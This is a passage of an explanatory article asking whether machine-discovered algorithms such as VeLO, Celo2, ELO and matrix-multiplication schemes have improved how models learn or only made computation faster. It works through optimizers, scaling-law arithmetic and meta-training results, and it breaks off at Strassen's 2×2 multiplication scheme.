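# Whether AI-found algorithms have changed how models learn or only made computation faster: AlphaTensor, AlphaDev, AlphaEvolve, Lion and learned optimizers

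## How to tell a faster computation from a better way of learning

An AI-found algorithm is a procedure discovered by a machine search rather than devised by a person. Since 2022, such searches have produced recipes for multiplying matrices (AlphaTensor), short sorting routines (AlphaDev), low-level programs for AI chips (AlphaEvolve), a rule for training neural networks (Lion) and a neural network that takes the place of such a rule (VeLO). All of these come from Google or its laboratory DeepMind. Several are relevant to training AI models, which raises the question of whether AI has begun to improve how AI learns.

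A faster program for multiplying matrices shortens a training run without changing the model it produces, whereas a better training rule changes the course of the run and produces a different model, possibly one that the old rule could never have produced. Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of how a training run works.

### What happens in a training run

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Large language models have billions of weights or more. Training starts from random weights and repeats one cycle many thousands of times. The network takes in a batch of text and, at each token (a word or a piece of one), assigns probabilities to what comes next. The loss measures how bad these predictions were. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. The computer then calculates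 the gradient, which is how much the loss would rise or fall for a small change in each weight. Finally, a rule called the optimizer uses the gradient to change the weights.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimated it at about six operations per weight per token. A model with a billion weights that trains on 20 billion tokens needs roughly 1.2 × 10^20 operations, nearly all of them in matrix multiplications.

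The simplest optimizer subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights. The standard one is AdamW, which Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, built out of the older Adam. For every weight w it keeps two running averages, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²

w ← w − η(αm/(√v + ε) + λw)

Here α is the learning rate, η a schedule that scales it over the run, ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and λ the weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero. The full algorithm also corrects both averages for having started at zero. Dividing by √v cancels the size of the gradient, so a weight whose gradient keeps the same sign moves by about α per step. If the sign keeps changing, m averages out near zero and the weight hardly moves. Adam's users had usually applied the same division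 to the weight decay, which made it weaker for weights with large gradients. Loshchilov and Hutter changed one line to take weight decay out of the division, and test error on image tasks fell by 15% in relative terms.

*Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Muon optimizer, which treats each weight matrix as a whole, whereas AdamW treats each weight separately. Muon keeps a running sum M of past gradient matrices. The singular value decomposition of this sum, M = UΣVᵀ, writes it as a sum of simple patterns, with the strength of each pattern in Σ. Muon discards the strengths and moves the weights along UVᵀ, in which every pattern counts equally. According to *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), the purpose is to let the network learn in rare directions as well as the few that dominate the gradient. Computing the decomposition exactly would take too much computation,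 so Muon approximates UVᵀ with five rounds of Newton–Schulz, which needs only matrix products. AdamW still handles the vectors and the embedding matrices (the tables that turn tokens into numbers). *MeqMuon* (2026) gives the Muon settings of three large Chinese models, Moonlight, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4.

People designed both AdamW and Muon, so they set the bar for anything that a machine finds.

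### Three kinds of gain and the questions that separate them

An *execution speedup* gives the same result from the same calculation, up to rounding, in less time or with fewer operations. With a *learning-efficiency gain*, training follows a different path and reaches the same quality with less data, compute or memory. A *capability gain* takes the trained model to a quality that the old method does not reach at any practical budget. Three questions sort a given result:

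1. Are the trained weights the same as before, up to rounding? If they are, the result is an execution speedup, and the sorting ends there.
2. If they differ, does the old method catch up once it gets a fixed multiple of the compute? Then the result is a learning-efficiency gain.
3. Does that multiple grow with scale, or does the old method stall? Then the result is a capability gain, or will become one at a large enough scale.

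Rounding can make two runs of the same procedure drift apart over thousands of steps, because chips keep only a few digits of each number and even adding the same numbers in another order can change the last digit. The test for a faster computation is therefore whether the old and new procedures would agree in exact arithmetic, and whether the rounding does any harm in practice. For example, *Gram Newton-Schulz* rearranges Muon's most compute-intensive step so that most of the work happens on smaller, square matrices. In exact arithmetic, the output is identical. In half precision, the number format that training commonly uses for speed, the first version made the loss jump and then filled the output with infinities. After a repair, which rebuilds the small matrix partway through, the new routine cut the time for that step by 40–50% and left validation perplexity (a measure of how well the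 model predicts unseen text) within 0.01 of the original. This is an execution speedup, even though the step is part of an optimizer. Since the step takes between 2% and 17% of a run, the whole run becomes perhaps 1–8% shorter.

For results that do change the weights, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides a useful notation. If the old method needs compute C to reach some loss, the new one needs C/f(C). An optimizer that halves the compute needed at every scale has f = 2. If f rises with C, the improvement matters in a different way at large scales. Where f is 16, someone training a toy model can still match the new method by running the old one with sixteen times the compute, but a run that already fills the largest data center can't be scaled up that far. If the old method stops improving at some loss, f is undefined for any lower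 loss, because no amount of compute would get the old method there.

Papers on optimizers usually report the speedup ratio, which is the amount of training data AdamW needs to reach a given loss divided by the amount the other optimizer needs. This ratio leaves out how much computation each step takes. For an n by m weight matrix, where n is the shorter side, an AdamW step takes on the order of nm operations and a Muon step on the order of n²m, so the saving in data overstates the saving in time.

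The discussion so far treats quality as one number. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues against this. A neural network's loss has many low points, and two optimizers can settle in different ones, with similar scores on the task at hand but different behavior elsewhere. In one experiment, a small network learned three scrambled versions of a digit-recognition task one after another. It kept more of the earlier versions when trained with Shampoo, a matrix-based optimizer like Muon, than with AdamW or plain gradient descent, and its internal representation took up fewer dimensions. The networks were tiny, and the paper presents its cases as closer to thought experiments than to a method. Still, a compute multiple based on loss could miss such differences. An optimizer might need just as much compute to reach a given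 loss and yet produce models that forget less, in which case the sorting questions should be asked about forgetting instead. For language models, nearly all the evidence concerns loss.

### The loss curve and what a percentage is worth

Loss falls with compute along a curve that researchers have traced over many orders of magnitude:

L(C) = E + kC^(−γ)

E is the floor, the part of the loss that comes from the unpredictability of text and that no model can remove. The rest, kC^(−γ), is the reducible loss. An execution speedup doesn't change the curve, but it provides a larger C for the same money. A learning-efficiency gain that saves the same multiple of compute at every scale lowers k. A gain that raises γ makes the curve steeper, so as runs get larger, the old method needs a growing multiple of the new method's compute to reach the same loss.

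Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent γ of about 0.050 for runs that divide their compute well between model size and data. With γ = 0.05, halving the reducible loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. A 1% gain in compute lowers the reducible loss by about 0.05% (a factor of 1.01^(−0.05)). Suppose that a new method raises γ to 0.06 and that both methods start from the same point. After a millionfold increase in compute, the old method has 50% of its reducible loss left and the new one has 44%, so the new method's loss is about 13% lower. To match that, the old method would need 10^7.2 times the starting compute, about 16 times as much as the new one used.

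| Change | Reducible loss | Compute the old method needs to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% more compute | −0.05% | 1.01× |
| 10% more compute | −0.5% | 1.1× |
| Twice the compute | −3.4% | 2× |
| γ from 0.05 to 0.06, over a thousandfold increase | −7% | 4× |
| γ from 0.05 to 0.06, over a millionfold increase | −13% | 16× |
| γ from 0.05 to 0.06, over a billionfold increase | −19% | 63× |

An exponent of 0.05 slightly understates the effect of small gains. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their curve without subtracting the irreducible loss, and fits that subtract it give steeper slopes. Gundlach and colleagues get an exponent of 0.093 for a modern language model, which means a 10% gain in compute lowers the reducible loss by 0.9%.

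Evidence from real language models mostly suggests that optimizers change k rather than γ. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction of Weight Vectors* (2026) fitted curves for AdamW, Muon and a variant of Muon and found exponents of about 0.05 for all three, so Muon's advantage was a lower curve with the same slope. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) fitted runs with fewer than a billion weights, then forecast the loss of a model with 1.5 billion. A formula in which all optimizers share their exponents and differ only by multipliers had less than half the error of separate fits for each optimizer. Most of the difference between optimizers was in how well they used data.

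*On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) reports contrary evidence from a simplified model, in which the first layer is random and fixed and only the last layer learns, so training reduces to linear regression. On data with roughly the statistics of natural language, loss fell with model size at an exponent of 0.12 for plain gradient descent, 0.16 for a stand-in for AdamW and 0.31 for a stand-in for Muon. Ramani and Jain attribute the difference to gradient descent learning the few strong patterns in the data while making little progress on the many weak ones, a problem that gets worse as the model grows. The result shows that an optimizer can in principle change the exponent, but they leave open whether any does so in a real network, where the features are also learned. The slower methods also ran for only 2,000 steps, so some of the gap may come from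 unfinished training.

### The objection that speed buys capability

Someone who builds training systems may find this distinction pedantic. When a faster kernel (a low-level program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix product, on a chip) saves time, a lab uses that time to train for longer or to train a larger model, and the loss falls. To a lab with a fixed budget, a kernel that cuts the cost of a run by 10% is worth as much as an optimizer that needs 10% less compute. Gundlach and colleagues also list advances that a count of operations misses, such as FlashAttention, which reduces running time without changing the number of operations, and the techniques for splitting one model over many chips, which made very large runs feasible. A large enough speedup raises the limit on what counts as a practical budget, and the definition of a capability gain depends on that limit.

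The sorting questions classify the discovery, not what a lab later does with the savings. Old and new training methods can use a faster kernel equally well, so the kernel doesn't affect comparisons between them. Going back to the slower kernel makes training take a little longer but produces the same model, whereas going back to the old optimizer produces a different one. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction between how a run is executed and how a model learns. It points out that a kernel can do no better than use its chip fully, while a better update rule changes what every later run can achieve with the same compute.

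A large speedup in execution can easily be worth more money than a small gain in learning efficiency, but it isn't evidence that a machine has discovered anything about learning.

### How often human research has changed the slope

A study by Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, provides the most useful comparison from human research for judging AI-found algorithms. Ho and colleagues had estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made language-model training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where that gain came from. They took a small Transformer (the design behind today's language models) with 3.6 million weights, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

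Most components improved efficiency only a little. A newer activation function gave a factor of 1.17 and a newer way of encoding word positions gave 1.44, while the choice among common learning-rate schedules made a difference of less than 5%. The larger gains came from the placement of the normalization step, at 1.87, and from using AdamW instead of plain gradient descent with momentum, at 1.67. The combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate ones. Including the gain from replacing the LSTM, an older design that reads text token by token and carries a memory forward, the separate estimates multiplied to 21.7, but the finished model was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM.

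They then trained whole families of models at growing sizes and fitted a loss curve to each. The modern Transformer had an exponent of 0.093 and one with 2017-style components had 0.089, so the later refinements lowered the curve but barely changed its slope. The curves for AdamW and plain gradient descent were also nearly parallel. The LSTM's exponent was only 0.067. By the arithmetic above, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4. Within the experiments, that advantage grew from 7.9 times at a high loss to 29 times at a lower one. Architectures do not always differ in slope. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) compared LSTMs with another recurrent design and found almost the same exponent for both.

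The other change whose value depends on scale is how to divide a compute budget between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues concluded from their fits that most new compute should go into larger models. In 2022, in the work that produced the model Chinchilla, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. The two recipes perform similarly at the sizes Kaplan and colleagues tested but diverge at larger ones.

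Extending the reconstruction to the compute of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, gives a 3,360-fold total gain. Moving from LSTM to Transformer accounts for a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rebalancing for 3.7, and everything that does not depend on scale for 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, where the factors add, the first two make up 88% of the gain.

The largest models in the experiments had 29 million weights and trained with about 10^17 operations, so the estimate assumes that the slopes measured there hold over about five more orders of magnitude. It also assumes that every architecture has the same floor of 1.9, that compute grew steadily from year to year, and that developers actually switched from the one recipe to the other. It takes a factor of two for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, from the literature, and it leaves out gains from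 better data and tokenizers. If the gap between the two slopes changes by a quarter either way while the curves stay fixed at 10^16 operations, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860. The share due to the two scale-dependent changes is more robust, since they account for most of the logarithmic gain in all of these variations. That share applies to only one level of compute, however, and at the smallest scales the gains that do not depend on scale would dominate.

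The Transformer is a better candidate than the Chinchilla rebalancing for a capability gain in the full sense. Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs predict tokens early in a passage as well as Transformers do but cannot match them on later tokens at any size they compared, so LSTMs appear to have stalled there. The Chinchilla rebalancing only corrects a misjudged split between model size and training data, and a rich lab could have afforded the extra cost of the old split.

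The same analysis points to a problem for machine search. Two curves with different slopes cross at some scale. Near that scale, the method with the steeper curve seems to offer no advantage, and at smaller scales it looks worse than the method it would replace. Gundlach and colleagues therefore warn that researchers may not recognize an important improvement until they have used a great deal of compute on it. A search program has to score thousands of candidates, which is practical only with small models and short runs. It will therefore find constant-factor savings much more readily than steeper slopes, unless someone tests its candidates at several sizes.

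## Learned optimizers from 2016 to VeLO and its successors

AdamW and Muon are formulas that people wrote. A learned optimizer replaces the formula with a small neural network that computes a change for each weight from the gradient and related statistics. A separate process, meta-training, runs this network on many tasks and adjusts its parameters according to the results. This makes learned optimizers the most direct attempt so far to have a machine work out how models should learn.

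Researchers tried learned optimizers on simple networks as early as 1992. Modern work starts from *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, which Andrychowicz and colleagues published in 2016. Their optimizer was a single LSTM that they applied to each weight separately, with its own memory for each. It can train a network of any size, because a larger network only needs more copies of it. On small problems it reached a lower loss than plain gradient descent or Adam.

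### The two loops of meta-training

Meta-training consists of one training process inside another. The inner loop is an ordinary training run, in which the learned rule U updates the weights w of some network:

w ← w − U(g, …; θ)

Here g is the gradient and θ is the rule's parameters. In plain gradient descent, U is αg, and the only number to adjust is the learning rate α. A learned optimizer has from a few hundred to millions of adjustable numbers. After N inner steps, the outer loop computes a score L(θ), usually the average training loss over the run or the final loss, and changes θ to lower that score. Then the inner loop starts again, often on a different task.

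Andrychowicz and colleagues improved θ in the obvious way, by computing the gradient of L(θ) backwards from the inner losses through the updates that led to them. This works for short runs but breaks down for long ones, because a small change in θ alters the first update, which alters the next gradient, and so on through the run. If each step magnifies the change by 1%, it is about 400 million times larger after 2,000 steps, and if each step shrinks it by 1%, almost nothing is left. *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2021) adds that the memory needed grows with the length of the run and that θ changes only once per complete run. Worse, L(θ) itself becomes jagged, so even an exact gradient mostly reflects the slope of the nearest bump.

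A common remedy is to cut the run into short segments and compute the gradient within each. The outer loop then favors whatever lowers the loss in the next few steps, even if it does harm later. Vicol and colleagues illustrate this with a one-parameter toy problem in which gradients estimated from short segments have the wrong sign. With segments of 1 or 10 steps, the method never found the solution. It needed segments of 100 steps to move in the right direction.

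Evolution strategies (ES) avoid the backward calculation. The outer loop draws a random perturbation ε of the rule's parameters, trains one network with θ + ε and another with θ − ε, and compares the results. With P such pairs and perturbations of standard deviation σ, the estimated gradient is

ĝ = (1/(2σ²P)) Σ εᵢ [L(θ + εᵢ) − L(θ − εᵢ)]

If the run with θ + ε ends better, θ moves in the direction of ε, and moves further if the difference is larger. The method needs no record of the intermediate steps. It also estimates the gradient of L averaged over a neighborhood of θ, which smooths out the bumps. However, each update to θ takes at least two complete training runs.

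Persistent evolution strategies (PES), which Vicol and colleagues introduced, return to short segments but avoid the bias. Plain truncated ES draws a fresh perturbation for each segment and weights it only by the loss in that segment. PES keeps the perturbed networks running from one segment to the next and adds up the perturbations each has undergone. If a network trains with ε₁ in the first segment and ε₂ in the second, PES multiplies the second segment's loss by ε₁ + ε₂, because both perturbations helped to produce the weights. The sum over all segments is an unbiased estimate of the blurred gradient as long as θ stays fixed. In practice θ changes during the run, so part of each network's history comes from a slightly outdated rule, but small outer steps keep the error down. Vicol and colleagues tested PES by meta-training an optimizer for a small image classifier, with runs of 1,000 steps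 cut into segments of four. PES found better rules than truncated ES and depended less on the starting point.

### How VeLO works

*VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) was by far the largest attempt at meta-training. The team at Google wanted one optimizer that would train almost any network without tuning.

The main difficulty in designing such a rule is limiting the compute it uses. The part that handles individual weights runs once for every weight at every step, so it must be tiny, but a tiny network can't hold a different strategy for every kind of task. VeLO solves this with two levels. The lower level is a multilayer perceptron (MLP, a plain network of stacked layers) with two hidden layers of four units each, which computes the update for a single weight. The upper level is an LSTM with 512 units, which runs only once per tensor (a weight matrix or vector) at each step. It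 produces the small MLP by mixing a bank of meta-trained MLPs in proportions that it computes. Each tensor therefore gets its own update rule, which can change during training, with little extra computation per weight. The copies of the LSTM also share a common signal, so the treatment of one layer can depend on what happens in the others.

Much of VeLO's input comes from earlier hand-designed optimizers. For each weight, it tracks three running averages of the gradient, with decay factors of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, and the average of the squared gradient that Adam uses. It also tracks the row and column averages of Adafactor, which saves memory by summarizing the squared gradients of a whole matrix. The LSTM receives summaries of these statistics and two inputs that AdamW's update formula doesn't use. One is the fraction of the run completed, which requires the user to state the total number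 of steps in advance. The other is the recent trend of the loss at several timescales, which lets the rule react if training starts to diverge.

No standard collection of training tasks existed, so Metz and colleagues generated one. A program drew random combinations of a network type, a dataset, a size, an activation function and other details. The networks included image classifiers, image generators, language models and other learned optimizers. Nearly all were very small; the plain image networks, for example, had layers of 8 to 128 units and worked on images between 4 and 32 pixels wide. The program also altered tasks at random, for example by rescaling the weights, adding noise to the gradients by estimating them indirectly, or lowering the numerical precision. Run times differed by several orders of magnitude, so another neural network predicted how long each task would take, and the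 program mostly chose fast ones.

VeLO's meta-training minimized the training loss at the end of the run, which Metz and colleagues found gave lower losses than minimizing the average over the run. They used plain evolution strategies (ES) with complete runs rather than persistent evolution strategies (PES). Complete runs take more compute but make it easy to target the final loss. Each outer update combined results from 10,000 to 40,000 tasks. Meta-training ran on 1,000 to 4,000 of Google's TPU chips for about four weeks and used about 4,000 TPU-months.

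The resulting rule is a network, unlike Lion's short formula, so Metz and colleagues had to study its behavior by experiment. Meta-training had given VeLO a learning-rate schedule that nobody had programmed, with a rapid increase at the start and a decay towards the end. Its step sizes differed by up to six orders of magnitude between tensors in the same model. Since only the final loss counted in meta-training, the loss sometimes stalls or even rises in the middle of a run and then drops sharply just before the end.

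### What VeLO achieved and where it failed

The main test was a set of 83 tasks, each small enough to train on one chip in under an hour. For each task, Metz and colleagues measured how many steps Adam needed to match VeLO's final loss. They tried 15 learning rates for Adam and did not tune VeLO. Adam needed more steps than VeLO on every task, over four times as many on about half of them and over 16 times as many on 14%. NAdamW, a variant of AdamW, was a stronger baseline. It used a decaying learning-rate schedule, and the researchers tried 1,000 settings for it on each task. One run of VeLO beat the best of these on more than 85% of the tasks.

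The comparison with NAdamW is more informative than the one with Adam. VeLO can shrink its steps based on how much of the run is left, whereas Adam was tuned only in its learning rate. Some of the fourfold speedup may therefore come from having a schedule, which any practitioner would add by hand. NAdamW had a schedule and VeLO still beat it most of the time, so VeLO's advantage on small tasks looks real.

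These speedups are also measured in steps rather than time. VeLO's calculation took about 46 times as long per weight as plain gradient descent, though the optimizer is normally a small part of the work of training. Metz and colleagues estimated an overhead of about 2% for Google's PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights spread over thousands of chips. In their own experiments, where the software was less efficient, the overhead ranged from minimal to twice the training time.

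VeLO's results on larger tasks were mixed. It matched or beat tuned Adam on five of six standard workloads from the benchmark organization MLCommons. In an experiment predicting crystal energies, 46,000 steps with VeLO gave a better result than 184,000 steps with the hand-tuned optimizer then in use. But a language model with 100 million weights often diverged in training until Metz and colleagues added weight decay, which brought back a setting to tune.

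The paper reports that VeLO's advantage disappeared in models above roughly 500 million weights. An image model with 650 million weights ended up clearly behind the tuned baseline. A language model with 8 billion weights was unstable and did worse, step for step, than one trained with untuned Adafactor at a quarter of the batch size. Results also got worse as runs approached 200,000 steps, the longest run length used in meta-training. On the crystal task, training for 200,000 steps or more gave a worse model than stopping earlier. On a reinforcement learning task in which a simulated four-legged robot learns to walk, VeLO did worse than Adam in one setup and never got the robot moving in another.

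In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), Rezk and colleagues tested VeLO on four MLCommons workloads against other optimizers at their default settings, which if anything should have favored VeLO. VeLO did not consistently reach a lower loss. It scored poorly on training speed but did well on time to reach a validation target. Rezk and colleagues also argued that the number of training steps, which the user must supply, is in effect a setting that needs tuning for each problem. This undermines the claim that VeLO needs no tuning, but it is a weaker objection to VeLO's performance, since the cosine schedules common with AdamW need the same number.

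The two evaluations conflict less than they first appear to. Metz and colleagues got their most striking results on tasks that resembled those in meta-training, and the MLCommons workloads are considerably larger. On those workloads, VeLO roughly matched a well-tuned Adam even in their own tests, and a different metric or baseline could tip a result that close either way.

Few people outside Google adopted VeLO. *Pylo*, which introduces a software library for learned optimizers, attributes this partly to VeLO's dependence on JAX, a programming framework that the paper estimates about 80% of the machine learning community doesn't use. The computing power needed for meta-training was another obstacle, since hardly anyone had enough to repeat the experiment with changes.

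### The repair with Celo and Celo2

A group around the Montreal institute Mila set out to do the same job with less compute. *Learning Versatile Optimizers on a Compute Diet* (Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues, 2025) presented Celo, which took only 24 GPU-hours to meta-train. Celo beat tuned hand-designed optimizers on a range of tasks but fell somewhat short of VeLO, and it did not generalize to large models. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, February 2026), which introduced its successor, attributes this failure to Celo learning its step-size schedule along with its update rule. A schedule that works for training a tiny network for 2,000 steps is unlikely to work for a language model.

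Celo2 therefore leaves the step size, the schedule and the weight decay to the user and learns only the update rule. It drops VeLO's LSTM and keeps a small MLP, now with eight units per layer, which every weight shares. Its inputs are the weight, the gradient and much the same running averages as in VeLO. The result then goes through three further operations before it changes a weight matrix:

1. Newton–Schulz, the procedure from Muon, turns the matrix of proposed changes into one in which every pattern counts equally.
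2. The optimizer rescales the result to a standard size, so that the typical change per weight doesn't depend on the raw numbers from the MLP.
3. The user's learning rate multiplies it.

AdamW handles the embeddings and the vectors, as it does for Muon.

Moudgil and colleagues meta-trained this rule on four image-classification tasks, with the images shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels. They used PES with segments of 50 steps and runs of at most 2,000. Meta-training took 4.5 hours on one GPU. VeLO's took about 650,000 times as many chip-hours, though on different chips.

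Although Celo2 took little compute to meta-train, it did better than VeLO on language, image and game tasks. It stably trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times larger than the networks in its meta-training, and ended ahead of both AdamW and VeLO. On an image task with runs of 50,000 steps, it reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps, even though VeLO's meta-training had included that type of network and a shrunken version of the dataset. On three Atari games, it matched AdamW while VeLO stalled.

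Part of Celo2's lead over AdamW could come from one setting, the decay factor for the running average of squared gradients that both optimizers keep. Moudgil and colleagues tried four values for Celo2 on a small language model and chose 0.95, which gave a loss of 3.812, against 3.893 for 0.999. They list 0.999 as the value for AdamW in the language experiments, though AdamW's other settings came from earlier searches with larger budgets than Celo2's. Beating AdamW is also less impressive than it was in 2022, because Muon beats it too.

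A simpler version of the optimizer without Newton–Schulz takes as long per step as Adam, and the full version makes training take about 1.3 times as long. It stores about five numbers per weight, including the weight itself, compared with three for Adam.

### ELO's longer runs and borrowed teacher

Celo2's meta-training used runs of at most 2,000 steps, while real runs last tens of thousands. Lengthening the meta-training runs doesn't help much. A half-trained optimizer's errors accumulate, so the late part of a long run gives a noisy training signal. Each new run also repeats early steps that the optimizer already handles well. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, July 2026) proposed ELO, a meta-training method that deals with both problems.

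ELO saves the inner network at the point in each run where its loss was lowest, which is usually just before progress stalls or training diverges. The next run resumes from that saved state with 80% probability and otherwise starts afresh. Resuming repeatedly lets the rule train on states tens of thousands of steps into a run without rerunning all the early steps each time. Used alone, this method made meta-training unstable, because the rule was trained on the hardest situations before it had learned anything reliable.

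Huang and colleagues therefore trained it with a teacher, a hand-designed optimizer. At each step, the teacher and the learned optimizer each produce an update, and the network being trained moves to a weighted average of the two results. At the start of meta-training, the teacher has all the weight, and the learned rule is trained only to imitate the teacher's updates, with more emphasis on their direction than on their size. The weight then shifts steadily until the learned rule acts alone and is trained only on the task loss, which lets it depart from the teacher's updates. Muon was the best teacher for Celo2's network, while Adam was the best for a simpler network that treats each weight separately.

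The improvement was large where the original rule was weak. With the simpler network, an image model's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 32.1% to 75.2%. With Celo2's network, which already performed well, accuracy rose from 75.9% to 76.4%, compared with 74.0% for AdamW. Meta-training took under seven GPU-hours.

On language models with 30 million and 124 million weights, ELO's version of Celo2 reached a lower loss than AdamW and Muon. At 1.3 billion weights, it improved on the original Celo2, but Muon had the lowest loss. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers carry over to other model sizes less well than strong hand-designed optimizers do.

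The largest test of ELO is more trustworthy than the other two because ELO's settings were chosen using the smaller models. The teacher was picked by comparing losses on the model with 30 million weights, and the 80% probability by comparing losses on the one with 124 million. Both of ELO's wins over Muon were therefore on tasks used to tune it. ELO lost on the model with 1.3 billion weights, which was not used for tuning. The length of the runs doesn't explain why ELO lost, because all three models trained for between 18,000 and 19,500 steps. The largest run also used fewer tokens per weight and bigger batches, so model size is the most likely cause but not the only possible one.

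### How much of the gain a machine found

Each repair since VeLO has moved some part of the optimizer back into human hands.

| Optimizer | Meta-training | What people supplied | Large language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeLO | 4,000 TPU-months | Input statistics, form of the update | Unstable at 8 billion weights |
| Celo | 24 GPU-hours | Much the same as for VeLO | Did not carry over |
| Celo2 | 4.5 GPU-hours | Also step size, schedule, output scaling, Newton–Schulz, AdamW for vectors and embeddings | Stable at 1.3 billion, ahead of AdamW |
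| ELO with Celo2 | 6.4 GPU-hours | All of the above, and Muon as an early teacher | Better than Celo2 at 1.3 billion, behind Muon |

The machine-found part of Celo2 is an MLP with a few hundred parameters, inside a procedure otherwise very similar to Muon. Moudgil and colleagues measured what the MLP contributes by training a language model with 124 million weights twice, with the same normalization, the same Newton–Schulz step and AdamW for the remaining parameters. The updates differed only in the matrix that went into Newton–Schulz, which was the usual running sum of gradients for Muon and the MLP's output for the learned rule. The final losses were 3.35636 for Muon and 3.35588 for the learned rule.

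By the loss curves from the previous section, a gap of 0.0005 corresponds to about 0.3% of compute, and repeating the two runs could easily reverse it. The learned rule had the lower loss for most of the run, so it may be doing something slightly different, but its advantage had nearly disappeared by the end. Both runs used a scaling factor of 0.2, which Moudgil and colleagues took from the version of Muon used for the Chinese model Kimi. Without that factor, Celo2's loss was 3.36785. That constant, which people had worked out for Muon, therefore made about 25 times as much difference as replacing Muon's momentum with a learned network.

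Orthogonalization may limit what the learned part can add. Newton–Schulz gives every pattern equal weight, so it discards anything the MLP has learned about how much weight each should get and keeps only what the MLP has learned about the patterns themselves.

Human choices also account for much of Celo2's ability to handle large models. In tests with 30 million weights and no Newton–Schulz step, normalizing the output lowered the loss from 3.961 to 3.812, roughly the same improvement as doubling the compute, by the same curves. Moudgil and colleagues chose this normalization, the number of units and the decay factor by looking at losses on language models. So although the meta-training used only 8 × 8 images, they had fitted the design as a whole to language by hand.

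Meta-training does contribute something. The version of Celo2 without Newton–Schulz uses the learned rule for every parameter, and it trained a model with 124 million weights stably. The outer loop found a rule that works on language models within a few hours, using only tiny images, which is remarkable given that human researchers took decades to arrive at Adam. But the rule received Adam's running averages as inputs, so it started from much of what those decades had produced. ELO goes further and begins by copying Muon, so meta-training can be credited only with the final rule's improvement over Muon, which so far is a lead on two small language models.

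### Where learned optimizers belong on the scale

A learned optimizer produces different weights, so none of these results is an execution speedup. VeLO clearly makes learning more efficient on small tasks, and the gain is large by the standards of hand-designed optimizers. Adam catches up, but often needs at least four times as many steps. Celo2 and ELO also make learning more efficient when compared with AdamW, including on a language model with over a billion weights, but neither has an established gain over Muon at that size.

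A few results hint at more than faster training. On one of VeLO's 83 tasks, a small network with dropout (a technique that randomly switches off units during training), all the optimizers with only a tuned learning rate failed. But NAdamW succeeded when a thousand settings were tried, so an older method could handle the task with a practical amount of tuning. In the crystal experiment, VeLO reached lower losses than the baseline even in longer runs. That would indicate a capability gain if the baseline had really stopped improving, but the baseline's longest runs don't show whether it had, and VeLO itself got worse when the runs were longer still. ELO's two-point lead over AdamW on ImageNet was measured at a fixed 50,000 steps, so AdamW might close the gap with more.

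The trend with model size is evidence against a capability gain, which would require an advantage that grows with scale. The advantage of learned optimizers has tended to shrink, and researchers would call a hand-designed optimizer with the same record a method for small models. VeLO was several times faster than Adam on small networks, level with it on medium-sized ones and worse on larger ones. ELO also went from ahead of Muon to behind it as models grew.

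Supporters can reply that this reflects how little large-scale training the rules have had, and doesn't show what a learned rule could do in principle. Only a handful of VeLO's meta-training tasks had 25 million weights or more, and Celo2 and ELO were meta-trained only on tiny image classifiers. Metz and colleagues expected learned algorithms to replace hand-designed ones throughout machine learning as compute grows, just as learned features replaced hand-designed ones in image recognition. Huang and colleagues consider large-scale meta-training crucial and say they lacked the compute to try it. They also suggest combining ELO with existing recipes for adjusting an optimizer to a model's width and depth, which would be another human contribution.

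The reply that more compute would help is fair, but VeLO's history makes it less convincing than it was in 2022. VeLO had vastly more meta-training than Celo2, on far more varied tasks, and still did worse at 1.3 billion weights. Celo2 did better because its update rule was better designed. More compute might work if it went into larger tasks, but those are the hardest to run in the outer loop. A single pair of perturbations in plain ES requires two complete training runs, and each of VeLO's outer updates drew on at least 10,000 tasks. PES spreads this computation over many updates but doesn't remove it. For now, that limits meta-training to small networks and short runs, where researchers could easily miss a steeper loss curve, as in other machine searches.

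## Matrix multiplication schemes from AlphaTensor to the exponent 9/4

Nearly all the arithmetic in a training run is matrix multiplication, so a faster way to multiply matrices would speed up most of the run. Multiplication schemes are also much easier to find by machine search than optimizers. Researchers can judge a learned optimizer only by noisy training runs, and an improvement on small networks may vanish on large ones. A multiplication scheme is a short list of formulas, and a computer can check almost instantly whether they give the right product.

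### Seven multiplications instead of eight

The textbook method computes each entry of a product C = AB from a row of A and a column of B. For 2 × 2 matrices, the top left entry is c₁₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁. Each of the four entries takes two multiplications, which makes eight in total. In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen managed with seven. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, give his products as follows:

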